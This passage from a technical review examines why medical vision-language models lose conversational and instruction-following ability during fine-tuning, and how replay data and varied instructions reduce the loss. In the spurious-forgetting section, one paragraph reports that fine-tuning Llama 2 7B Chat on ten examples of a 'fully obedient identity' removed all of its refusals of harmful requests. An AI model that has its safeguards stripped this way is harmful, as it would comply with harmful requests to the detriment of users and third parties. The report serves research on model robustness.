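Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA on much narrower data. They trained a separate version on each of four collections of labelled pictures, one of handwritten digits and three of photographs. They then asked each version to choose the name of the object in a picture from a list in the prompt.

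Given a photograph of an aeroplane, the version trained on digits output "The airplane is 8." It identified the object but added a digit, as in its training answers. Two versions trained on other photographs output "butterfly" and "aircraft carrier", neither of which was among the ten permitted answers. The test measures image classification, but these outputs also fail to follow an instruction.

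The damage depended on which weights the team trained. When the team froze the language model and trained only the projector, one pass over a set of photographs improved accuracy on the other photograph sets, and accuracy fell only with further passes. When the team also trained the language model, using LoRA, accuracy on the other sets fell after a single pass. Training on digits, the least varied data, worsened performance on every other set even when the team trained only the projector.

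Freezing the language model is therefore only a partial safeguard, as the caption training of LLaVA-Med also showed with medical images.

### One set of weights and a narrow loss

All these stages change weights that the model also uses for conversation. Let $L_{\text{med}}$ be the loss on the medical data and $L_{\text{chat}}$ the loss on good conversational replies, which medical training normally never computes. After one small update with learning rate $\eta$, the chat loss changes by approximately

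$$\Delta L_{\text{chat}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{chat}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{med}}$$

The gradients of the medical and conversational losses are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Medical training also improves conversation when these gradients point in similar directions, but each medical update makes conversation worse when they oppose each other. Reinforcement learning can cause the same damage when the reward covers only medical accuracy.

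In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) observed that when a small text-only model began training on a new task, the weight updates that reduced its loss on the new task increased its loss on the old one.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how training on new facts can affect old ones that never appear in the new data. In their simplified text-only model, each question has a part in common with all other questions and a part of its own. Let $h_a$ be the model's internal state for an old question $a$, from which it computes the answer. During training on new facts, this state changes at the rate

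$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\, \bar{\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity between questions (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of soft targets) and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so all the old states move in the same direction. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the errors point the same way and add up, and the model becomes more likely to use that part of the vocabulary for old questions too. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the errors largely cancel.

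Medical question sets seem likely to meet the conditions for such a shift, because their prompts resemble one another and many of their answers are "yes", "no" or the name of a finding. This is an inference from a study of factual recall that included no images or dialogue.

### A toy example with one-word answers

An invented example shows how large the effect of a single shared shift can be. Suppose that after every word a chat model has a 5% chance of ending its answer. Its answers then average 1/0.05 = 20 words. The model computes this chance from a score called the stop logit, $z$:

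$$p_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A chance of 5% corresponds to $z = -2.94$. A developer now fine-tunes the model on questions about scans that all have one-word answers, and this raises the stop logit by 4. The new value is 1.06, so

$$p_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.06}} \approx 0.74, \qquad \text{mean length} = \frac{1}{0.74} \approx 1.35 \text{ words}$$

This change cuts the loss on the end marker after a one-word answer from 3.0 to 0.3, so training strongly favours it. But if the shift applies to every prompt, patients who ask for an explanation of a scan will also get answers averaging 1.35 words, and the share of answers with at least ten words will fall from 63% to about five in a million.

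The model in this example has lost none of its knowledge of scans or its ability to explain them, since lowering the stop logit by 4 would restore its old behaviour exactly. In a real model, the stop logit also depends on the prompt and the text so far, so the model can learn to stop early only when the user wants a one-word answer. The loss favours that distinction only if the training data also includes requests for longer answers.

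### Learning the format before the task

The toy example assumes that a model learns the form of the training answers and then applies it everywhere. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, showed this happening in mT5, a text-only pretrained model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". During training, they also tested it on general knowledge questions, each preceded by one worked example. After 300 steps, it answered 90% of these questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of these two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate from English to German.

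To find out when the model learned the format, the team shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data. A model can still learn from the shuffled copy that the answer must be "True" or "False", but not which one is correct. At the first step, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model was therefore learning mostly the format at first and the task itself later.

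This suggested a remedy, which Wang and colleagues call ProMoT. They first froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the input. These vectors encoded most of the format. Then they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it in place. For other tasks they removed the soft prompt, which also removed most of the model's tendency to answer in that format.

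The original model answered 17.6% of the general knowledge questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 0.15%, while ProMoT kept it at 17.6%. ProMoT was also slightly more accurate on the task being trained, at 92.8% compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. This result depended on the order of ProMoT's stages. Training the soft prompt and the model together reduced accuracy on the knowledge questions to 0.75%.

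This is good evidence that the format caused most of the damage in that experiment, since the model could learn the same task without it. Format does not explain all of the damage, because the ProMoT model still scored only about half as well as the original on German translation. Training on a second kind of answer also helped. With English-to-French translation mixed into ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 15.8% of the knowledge questions correctly, although its summaries remained very poor.

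mT5 was not a chat model, so the experiment shows what narrow answers can do to a pretrained model's use of examples. A chat model has learned to respond to many kinds of request and may resist longer. Medical data can be just as uniform, however, and long answers do not remove the problem. A model trained only on radiology reports can learn their style before it learns to recognise the findings.

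### Mistaking one task for another

A model can also fail because it treats the request as a different task. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed this explanation in 2024. A simple way to write the idea is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $k$ a task that the model can perform, such as writing a report or explaining a result to a patient. Fine-tuning on reports may leave the ability to explain, $p(y \mid x, k)$, almost untouched. But it raises the probability $p(k \mid x)$ that the model treats any prompt with an X-ray as a request for a report. According to Palit and colleagues, the 2024 work found that a different prompt can restore abilities that a language model seems to have lost.

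In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect inside four text-only chat models. A function vector summarizes how a model performs a task. Researchers compute it by adding up the average activity of the attention heads that matter most for the task (ten in this study). The team fine-tuned the models on several tasks in sequence and concluded that forgetting came mainly from activating the wrong functions, and that the old ones had mostly not been overwritten.

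Some scores fit the conclusion that training does not erase the abilities a model seems to lose. Llama 2 7B Chat fell to 67% of its original score on a counting task after two rounds of training, then rose to 122% two rounds later. An erased ability would be unlikely to return during training on other tasks.

Prompting does not always help. After training on one sequence of classification tasks, the same model lost 4.5 points on general tests without examples in the prompt and 19.6 points with five worked examples. It then scored lower on average with the examples than without them. Examples should make the intended task clearer, so this training had apparently also damaged the model's ability to use them.

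Training on longer answers can do more harm than training on short ones. Llama 3 8B lost 10.7 points on the general tests after training on tasks that required longer text, compared with 5.2 after classification tasks, probably because most of the general tests had short answers. Training seems to do the most harm to abilities that need a different kind of answer from the one in the training data.

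*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) interprets large changes in function vectors differently, as a possible sign that fine-tuning has damaged or erased the circuit for a task. Researchers can't tell from this measurement alone whether the ability survives, so they also have to try to restore it.

### Forgetting that a little training reverses

Zheng and colleagues trained a text-only model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

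The team then tried to recover the old ability by retraining the model for one pass on questions about half of the old facts, and tested it on the other half. The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The team's model scored nearly 100% after the first 150 steps of new training and still scored 96% at the end.

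Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They argue that performance depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and that the new training mainly disrupted the alignment. When they froze the model's lower layers during the new training, accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%.

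They saw a similar reversal in a real chat model. Llama 2 7B Chat refused all the harmful requests in a safety test, but refused none after the team fine-tuned it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Fine-tuning it again on ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Refusing is part of how a chat model responds to users, so this result is more relevant to conversational ability than the result on recalling birthdays.

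*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that such rapid swings happen because task alignment mostly affects only the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a little training would be enough to disturb or restore that alignment.

Brief training may restore an ability when prompting fails to. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions. After a later round of fine-tuning, it often answered without reasoning first. Two methods of making it keep reasoning each recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the ability looked lost. But five training updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of the gap to a comparison model that had gone through the same later round, which indicates that the ability had only been suppressed.

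Some forgetting is real, however. Palit and colleagues distinguish a shift that all old facts share from a slower drift that differs for each fact. In their simplified model, the shift hides the old facts and then partly reverses as new ones are learned, while the drift keeps growing and gradually destroys the old facts.

They found both effects in OLMo 2 1B, a text-only pretrained model. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, recall never recovered by itself. The kind of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful for the new task and training did not reverse it. The model still held most of the old facts. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored its recall of them, while removing a random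 direction of the same size had no effect.

Medical data probably resembles the product facts more closely, because the scan type and the question's wording both give clues to the answer. If so, more medical training will not restore conversational ability on its own, and it will add to the slow drift.

### When a prompt or brief retraining should work

The explanations can all be true of the same model, but they predict different results when a developer tries to restore a lost ability.

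| Explanation | Would a clearer prompt restore the ability? | Would a little retraining restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has overwritten the weights that the ability needs | No | No, the model has to learn it again |
| The model applies the training format to every request | Only if the prompt still influences the format | Yes, with answers in varied formats |
| The model mistakes the request for another task | Yes, if the prompt makes the task clear | Yes |
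| Spurious forgetting: task alignment is lost and knowledge remains | Not necessarily | Yes |

The published medical models Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-1.5-4B often ignored formats even when the prompt spelled them out. The tests did not include brief retraining, so they cannot show whether the models' ability to follow the formats was suppressed or lost.

Retraining results are harder to interpret for conversation than for facts. A model cannot guess the birthday of an invented person, but it can learn a simple output format from scratch in very few steps, so quick recovery does not prove that the old ability survived. A stricter test is to retrain the model on a few kinds of instruction and test it on others, as Zheng and colleagues did when they retrained on half of the facts and tested the other half. If a model retrained on JSON and bullet points also gets better at using earlier turns and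 asking for missing scans, the medical training probably suppressed those abilities without erasing them.

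## Mixing general conversation data into medical training

Replay adds general examples to the medical data, and with them the loss on conversational replies that medical training otherwise leaves out. If a share $s$ of the examples is general, the average loss becomes

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-s)\,L_{\text{med}} + s\,L_{\text{gen}}$$

Training now penalizes updates that sharply raise the general loss $L_{\text{gen}}$, even if they help with the medical data. But $L_{\text{gen}}$ covers only the examples in the mix, so a developer who replays only short questions about photographs will preserve the model's ability to answer such questions briefly, but perhaps little else.

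### Choosing the examples

Text-only chat is the cheapest material. It gives the model practice in obeying constraints and matching the length of its answers to the request, but only on prompts without images. General image questions add images to the prompts, but they don't guarantee that the model will keep these abilities. Lingshu-7B lost format compliance on images even though its training data included such questions. Only multi-turn dialogue gives practice in using earlier turns. The medical studies of replay do not compare these kinds of data, so a developer who needs all of these abilities should include all three kinds.

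Raw web text is a poor substitute for conversation data. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a text-only chat model, on about 70 million tokens of synthetic text based on Brazil's clinical guidelines. The model's IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 69.3. Mixing in an equal amount of English web text left the score at 69.3 and lowered accuracy on open questions about the guidelines from 86.3% to 80.0%. With about a quarter as much medical text, adding web text raised IFEval slightly, from 75.8 to 77.1.

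In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues found that including 1% pretraining data in the finetuning mix is enough to stop a language model from forgetting its pretraining data. This result is about predicting general text, so it isn't evidence that 1% preserves conversational ability.

The variety of the replay data matters as well as its quantity. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of replay data at the same overall ratio and reports less forgetting with the set that covers more facts. Covering more kinds of request probably reduces forgetting too.

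General conversation data should be mixed into every training stage that can change the model's replies. This includes caption alignment, which damaged LLaVA-Med's replies even though it trained only the projector.

### From a ratio to a batch

Developers usually state the proportion as a ratio of medical to general examples. At a ratio of 1:$r$, the general share of the mix is $s = r/(1+r)$. With 60,000 medical examples, 1:0.5 means adding 30,000 general ones. They make up a third of the mix, so a batch of 96 contains 32 of them on average. A ratio of 1:0.2 means 12,000 general examples, or 16 per batch, and 1:1 means 60,000, or 48 per batch. The developer has to shuffle the two kinds together, because if all the general examples come first, training on the medical ones can undo their effect, as training on later sums undid the learning of earlier ones in McCloskey and Cohen's network.

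Example counts can misrepresent how much the general data contributes to training, because many training programs average the loss over answer tokens. Suppose that medical answers average 10 tokens and general replies 200. At a medical-to-general ratio of 1:0.5, the medical answers contain 0.6 million tokens and the general ones 6 million, so a third of the examples supply 91% of the tokens in the loss. If the medical answers are instead 200-token reports and the general ones have 10 tokens, the general share is only 2.4%. Both the example share and the token share are worth recording.

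### What "general ability" scores measure

Replay studies often judge their results by a general-ability score that has little to do with conversation. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and keeps track of a dialogue. The tests relevant to replay also differ in which of these they measure.

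| Test | What the model has to do | Part of conversation measured |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, C-Eval | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions | None |
| BBH, MBPP | Solve reasoning problems or write short programs | None |
| MMBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about general images | None directly |
| IFEval | Obey constraints that a program can check | Instruction following |
| AlpacaEval | Write replies that an LLM judge compares with another model's | Quality of single replies |
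| MT-Bench, second turn | Respond to a follow-up request | Use of earlier turns |

All of these tests except MMBench are text-only.

### The Doctor Sun experiments

In *Doctor Sun*, Xue, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested mixing ratios in a medical vision-language model for Chinese and English. Its language model is a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that the team had already trained on medical text. They trained eight versions of the full model, each with the same 250,000 medical examples for alignment and 60,000 for instruction tuning, and varied only the general data. The general data came from the training collection of Bunny, a general vision-language model, and included image and text-only instructions.

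Ratios in the table are of medical to general data. The accuracy columns cover closed questions, and BLEU-1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Alignment ratio | Instruction ratio | MMBench | VQA-RAD accuracy, % | PathVQA accuracy, % | VQA-RAD BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 1:0 | 1.9 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 0.359 |
| 1:0 | 1:0.2 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 0.182 |
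| 1:0 | 1:0.5 | 24.0 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 0.228 |
| 1:0 | 1:1 | 31.4 | 57.0 | 51.5 | 0.203 |
| 1:1 | 1:0 | 25.7 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 0.375 |
| 1:1 | 1:0.2 | 46.7 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 0.188 |
| 1:1 | 1:0.5 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 0.253 |
| 1:1 | 1:1 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 0.187 |

Including general data in the alignment stage raised the MMBench score by 21 to 27 points, regardless of which instruction data was used afterward. During instruction tuning, the first 12,000 general examples raised the score by 18 to 21 points, and the next 48,000 raised it by only 6 to 11 more.

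Mixing in general data does not consistently lower medical scores. Xue and colleagues report a loss of about 2.3% from mixing during alignment, but during instruction tuning the 1:0.5 ratio gave the best result on 11 of 20 measures. VQA-RAD has only 451 test questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

BLEU-1 fell by a third to a half as soon as general data was added to instruction tuning, although accuracy on closed questions mostly held or rose. The most likely reason is that the model's answers became longer, since the reference answers are short. Xue and colleagues likewise interpret the higher BLEU-1 of the medical-only versions as a sign of concise answers. The drop in BLEU-1 is the only hint in these scores that conversational style changed.

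The team chose ratios of 1:1 for alignment and 1:0.5 for instruction tuning to balance medical skill, general ability and training cost. The finished Doctor Sun scored 53.6 on MMBench and 64.1% on the closed questions of VQA-RAD. It scored well above the test version with the same ratios on both, so something else in its training must also have changed.

These ratios are a reasonable starting point, but the experiment does not show that they preserve conversation. The team did not run a chat benchmark on the eight versions. Their language model started as text-only, so the general images taught it a new skill as well as protecting old ones. The versions with more general data also trained for longer.

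A score near zero suggests that a model is failing to follow instructions. LLaVA-Med scored 0.3 on MMBench, and Xue and colleagues report that most answers from the earlier medical models were empty or irrelevant. In manual tests, those models answered medical questions correctly but could not follow general instructions well enough for a realistic doctor-patient conversation.

Xue and colleagues trained the text-only language model inside Doctor Sun in two rounds, the first on about 300,000 medical examples and the second on 200,000 general and 50,000 medical examples. The second round raised the BBH reasoning score from 40.1% to 55.9% and the score on a Chinese medical exam from 37.1% to 41.5%. The researchers argue that a single mixed round wastes computation, but they did not test one. They also did not report the original chat model's scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement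 was recovery of ability lost in the first round.

### General instructions in InfiMed-Foundation

*InfiMed-Foundation* used far more general data. To prevent forgetting, its medical instruction stage combined medical question sets with MAmmoTH-VL, a general collection of about 10 million image instructions with detailed reasoning. The stage had about 11.69 million examples in total, so up to 86% of them could be general. The researchers first removed refusals such as "Sorry, I can't" from the general data. This also removed practice in declining requests, which a medical assistant sometimes has to do.

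The last stage was much smaller and more balanced. It used about 304,000 examples, of which 180,000 (59%) were general. The team cut down the largest medical sets so that none would dominate.

Their ablation does not isolate the effect of the general data. Average accuracy on seven medical image tests was 56.4% with all stages, 53.8% without the medical instruction stage and 53.4% without the last stage. Both of these stages contained medical and general examples, so removing either stage removed both kinds of data. The team did not train a version on the medical examples alone, and the comparison includes no test of conversation.

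### Replay without the original training data

In the strict sense, replay reuses the data that taught the model its earlier ability. The developers of Jupiter-N, a fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Super, could do this because the original model's post-training data is public. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing part of that data with new outputs from the unmodified model to help preserve its instruction following and conversation. Most chat models are released without their training data, so developers have to use other people's chat data or generate some with the original chat model.

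Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared these options on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only chat model. Every mix was 17% medical questions and 83% general data. To recover the kinds of request the model had probably trained on, they gave it only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, which produced 100,000 requests. In the simplest version, the same model answered each request once. In the full version, three models each wrote three answers per request, then graded all nine to choose the best.

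The source of the general data hardly mattered for instruction following. The original model scored 81.0 on IFEval, and after training it scored between 80.4 and 82.7 with eight public datasets, 81.3 with the simplest self-generated data and 81.9 with the full version. The source mattered more for difficult mathematics, where the original model scored 23.3, the versions with public data scored between 15.4 and 22.3, and those with self-generated requests scored between 23.1 and 23.3. Ding and Wang did not train a version without general data and gave no medical scores, so their results don't show how much the general data protected the model's abilities or how it affected medical performance. Their learning rate of one millionth may also have limited the forgetting.

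Self-synthesized rehearsal is a more elaborate procedure for generating replay data. The idea that a language model can write its own replay data goes back at least to a method called LAMOL from 2020, which *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* cites. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, proceed as follows:

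1. They show a pretrained model two examples of an instruction with an answer, and it writes a new pair. Different examples lead to different pairs.
2. The chat model whose abilities they want to keep writes a new answer to each instruction, which replaces the first answer.
3. An algorithm groups the pairs by similarity, and the team keeps those near the centre of each group to get a varied selection.
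4. They mix the selected pairs with the new training data.

The first step uses a pretrained model because fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to imitate examples. A pretrained model other than the one the chat model came from worked about as well. Hand-written examples can replace the original training data as a starting point.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, an early text-only chat model, by training it on five non-medical tasks, including summarization and translation. Before this training, its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 21.1% of the time on AlpacaEval, with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate fell to 8.8% without replay, but only to 19.7% when the training included about 520 synthetic examples, 1% of the size of Alpaca's original training set. The same number of real Alpaca examples gave 19.5%. The synthetic examples prevented almost 90% of the loss in reply quality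 but less than half of the loss in knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without replay and to 37.1% with the synthetic examples.

A model's own answers may be better replay material than the original ones. In another experiment on Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept real instructions from earlier tasks but had the model rewrite the answers. This preserved performance on the earlier tasks better than replaying the original answers. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them should change the model less.

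None of these experiments included images. The same approach could work for a vision-language model. Before medical training begins, the developer would have the original chat model answer varied questions about general images, including follow-up questions, and store the answers.

General data from outside sources can itself change a model's behavior. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned text-only chat models on 60,000 examples, half of them general and half legal or medical. With the legal mix, the Llama models still lost 13.5% of their original instruction-following score and 16.6% of their multi-turn score, and their verbosity fell by 35.8%. The Qwen models lost only 2.1% in instruction following. Medium-sized models trained on general data alone did not consistently forget less. Their instruction following was slightly worse than with the legal mix, and their format compliance was slightly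 better.

### Earlier comparisons of text-only models

Two studies from 2024 supported mixing in general data, though neither tested dialogue. *Me-LLaMA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models whose continued pretraining used different ratios of medical to general data. The Me-LLaMA models, trained at 4:1, gained 1 to 2 points on MMLU over the LLaMA 2 models they started from. PMC-LLaMA 13B, at 19:1, lost 3.0 points, and the two Meditron models, at 99:1, lost 1.2 and 1.4.

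Meditron had the least general data but lost less than PMC-LLaMA, so the ratio cannot be the whole explanation. The models also trained on different medical corpora. The comparison does not measure loss of conversational ability, because all of them started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to converse, and MMLU tests only knowledge. Xie and colleagues later included 20,000 general conversations among the 214,595 instruction-tuning examples, but did not test a version without them.

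Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise*, tried to repair six already trained medical models by fine-tuning them again on general instructions. They then tested the models on an open-book medical exam. Each prompt contained the relevant knowledge, and the model had to use it to answer and output only the correct option.

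HuatuoGPT-II's exam score rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, and three other models gained 5 to 8 points. PULSE barely changed, and DISC-MedLLM lost 4.8 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that these two already had a good balance of data. The exam tests reading and following an output format together, so the gains could reflect improvement in either. Yang and colleagues had observed medical models losing track of symptoms after two or three turns, but their exam does not test multi-turn conversation. They also did not report closed-book medical scores after the repair, so its effect on medical skill is unknown.

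In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5 on mixes containing 10% to 90% general data. A larger share of general data usually improved the exam score modestly. The 7B model scored 63.0% with 90% general data and 59.7% with 10%.

### Compute, dilution and data quality

If the amount of medical data stays fixed, a medical-to-general ratio of 1:$r$ multiplies the number of training examples by $1+r$, so a ratio of 1:0.5 adds 50%. For the same 60,000 medical examples, the mix used by Ding and Wang would require about 293,000 general ones, making training nearly six times as long. Their full procedure also requires 900,000 answers and 2.7 million grades. The simplest version requires 100,000 answers and no grades, and it scored only 0.6 points lower on IFEval.

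Replay takes much more compute in continued pretraining than in instruction tuning. Xie and colleagues needed about 700 hours on 160 processors, or 112,000 processor-hours, for one pass of pretraining with their 70-billion-parameter model. General data made up a fifth of the training data, so it accounts for about 22,400 of those processor-hours. One pass of instruction tuning took about 560 processor-hours in total.

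With a fixed training budget, each general example replaces a medical one. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), 59 replay examples replaced examples of the new task. With self-generated replay, the models forgot 3.5% of the answers they had previously got right on held-out tasks, compared with 5.0% for random replay, but the gain on the new task was 0.49 points instead of 0.98. Replaying general pretraining data can also improve performance on the target task, according to Kotha and Liang (2026), as cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026).

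Even when compute is plentiful, training on a public dataset teaches the model to converse less well if the replies in it are worse than those the original chat model would write. A developer can check this beforehand by having the original chat model answer a sample of the same prompts and comparing the two sets of replies. Where the model's replies are better, the developer should use them instead of the public ones, after removing any model replies that are wrong or needlessly long.

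## Rewriting reports and labels as instructions and dialogue

Replay does not change the medical examples. If each one pairs an X-ray with a full report, they still train the model to answer any question about an X-ray with a full report. A developer can also rewrite the medical examples so that the same findings appear in many kinds of answers.

Take again the invented report on the woman with a fever and a cough. Its findings were consolidation in the right lower lobe, blunting of the right costophrenic angle and no pneumothorax, and its impression was pneumonia with a small pleural effusion. Suppose the training set contains her X-ray with $K$ different requests, equally often, and each request has an answer in a different format. A model that ignores the request can do no better than give each format a probability of $1/K$. Compared with a model that uses the request, its average loss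 per answer is higher by

$$\Delta L = \log K$$

With ten formats, $\Delta L$ is 2.3, so training strongly favours reading the request. If all $K$ requests have the same answer, $\Delta L$ is zero however the requests are worded, so varying the prompts is useful only if the answers vary with them.

### Ten tasks from chest X-ray reports

RaDialog, a chest X-ray assistant that first appeared as a preprint in 2023, was an early attempt to vary both. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) warn in *RaDialog* that training only on images and reports makes a language model worse at every task except writing reports. They assembled about 580,000 training samples covering ten tasks, with ten prompt wordings for each.

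Six of the tasks use answers from existing datasets. These tasks are writing the findings section, writing the impression, identifying which findings are present, answering detailed questions for a structured report, explaining which part of a report points to a disease, and naming the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The other four are summarizing a report, rewriting it in plain language, correcting it, and answering questions about a region such as the heart. For these, a language model without the medical fine-tuning wrote the answers, which served as stand-in ground truth. Pellegrini and colleagues acknowledge that the generated answers are imperfect, but included them to keep training the model on general language tasks, much like the self-generated replay data described earlier, but with medical content.

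In this format, the invented report becomes the first reply of a conversation. The user might then ask for a one-sentence summary or an explanation that a child would understand. In a correction sample, the first draft misses a pleural effusion, the user points it out, and the reference answer is the amended report. All of these follow-ups require the model to use an earlier turn.

Earlier turns can also be wrong or incomplete, and a model given the report may stop using the image. For questions that can be answered from the image alone, the team therefore randomly kept the whole report in the conversation, deleted half of its sentences, or deleted all of it. If the deleted half of the invented report includes both mentions of the effusion, the model has to find the fluid on the X-ray.

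The team trained two designs of the model, each once on reports alone and once on all ten tasks. One design uses a separately trained module that condenses the image into 32 tokens, and the other uses a simple projector with 196 tokens. The table measures report accuracy as an F1 score over 14 findings, which is high only if the model reports most of the true findings and few false ones.

| Measure | 32-token design, reports only → ten tasks | 196-token design, reports only → ten tasks |
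|---|---|---|
| Report accuracy (F1) | 39.4 → 38.6 | 39.7 → 39.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about one finding (F1) | 1.8 → 39.7 | 29.3 → 36.1 |
| Listing all findings (F1) | 9.8 → 40.3 | 16.2 → 40.1 |
| Rise in report accuracy after a user's correction, points | 10.5 → 33.1 | 25.0 → 33.4 |
| Naming the X-ray view (% correct) | not reported | 8.0 → 97.1 |

The additional tasks lowered report accuracy by less than one point. The report-only model scored 8% on naming the view, far below what guessing among the few possible views would give, so it probably named no view in most cases.

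However, every task in the table was part of the ten-task training, so the results show that the model can learn ten kinds of reply almost as easily as one, but not that it kept abilities it had before. Pellegrini and colleagues also did not train a version without the four generated tasks, so it is unknown how much the stand-in answers contributed. In the 32-token design, the report-only model made four passes over its data while the ten-task model made one, and the extra passes may have made the report-only model more rigid.

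There is little evidence of how well RaDialog handles tasks it was not trained on. A radiologist compared its 32-token version with XrayGPT, another medical model, on 50 X-rays without knowing which model had written which responses. The follow-up requests included three kinds absent from the training data: translation into German, general medical questions, and recommendations for further tests or treatment. The radiologist preferred RaDialog's conversation in 71% of cases. The team did not compare RaDialog with Vicuna, the chat model it was built from, or run a general chat benchmark.

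### Instruction warping

RaDialog's prompts cover ten tasks, whereas hospital software may require formats that nobody anticipated. For ClinFusion, Yuan and colleagues used a procedure they call instruction warping to produce a much wider range of requests from medical data they already had:

1. The team wrote 120 seed instructions by hand, covering different clinical roles, situations and formatting requirements.
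2. A language model expanded the seeds into about 21,000 instruction templates, or 175 per seed on average.
3. The team applied the templates to existing samples by "schema-based recomposition", which rearranges a sample's contents to fit the structure that the template requires.

A seed for the invented case might ask for the main findings as JSON, for use in an emergency department. The expanded templates could change the department, the field names or their order, or ask for a numbered list. The reference answer for one template would be `{"finding": "pleural effusion", "side": "right", "size": "small"}`, and for another it would be the same information in a sentence under the heading "Impression". The medical content always comes from the original report, so radiologists do not have to do any new work.

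A template can also include a field that the source has no information for. The invented report gives no confidence level, so if the template had a confidence field, the developer would have to make up a value or leave the field empty. An empty field or "not stated" is the better training example because it teaches the model what to do when information is missing.

ClinFusion's training corpus also included general data, which made up 4.9 million of its 22.2 million samples (about 22%, or a medical-to-general ratio of about 1:0.28). The corpus contained 12.6 million medical samples with images, 4.7 million medical text samples, 3.4 million general samples with images and 1.5 million general text samples.

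The finished models kept nearly all of their format compliance on MedIF-Bench, but no published ablation isolates the effect of warping or of the general data. Yuan and colleagues' ablations compare image encoders and ways of combining them, using scores on medical questions and reports. A developer could measure the effect of warping alone by training two small models on the same medical and general samples and warping the medical prompts and answers for only one.

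### Answers in the original model's own style

Supervised fine-tuning penalizes correct paraphrases as well as errors, so training on reference answers from radiologists or another company's model changes the fine-tuned model's style, even when the developer wants to change only its medical knowledge. Jing, Fei and Lu (2025), in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, tried to remove the difference between the reference answers' style and the model's own before training. They worked with the general vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and QwenVL and completed the work in November 2023.

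Their method uses the language model inside the vision-language model to rewrite reference answers in its own style without changing their meaning. The language model receives the question and the reference answer, but not the image. It then compares the two versions, and if the new one adds, omits or changes anything, the original stays in the training set. The team rewrote only open-ended conversations about images, which made up roughly a quarter of the visual training data, because one-word answers leave little room for style.

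For example, a dataset might answer the question "What does the X-ray show?" with "RLL consolidation, blunted R costophrenic angle, no pneumothorax." The original chat model might rewrite this as "The X-ray shows consolidation in the lower lobe of the right lung and blunting of the right costophrenic angle. There is no pneumothorax." The rewritten answer states the same facts in wording closer to what the model would have produced on its own.

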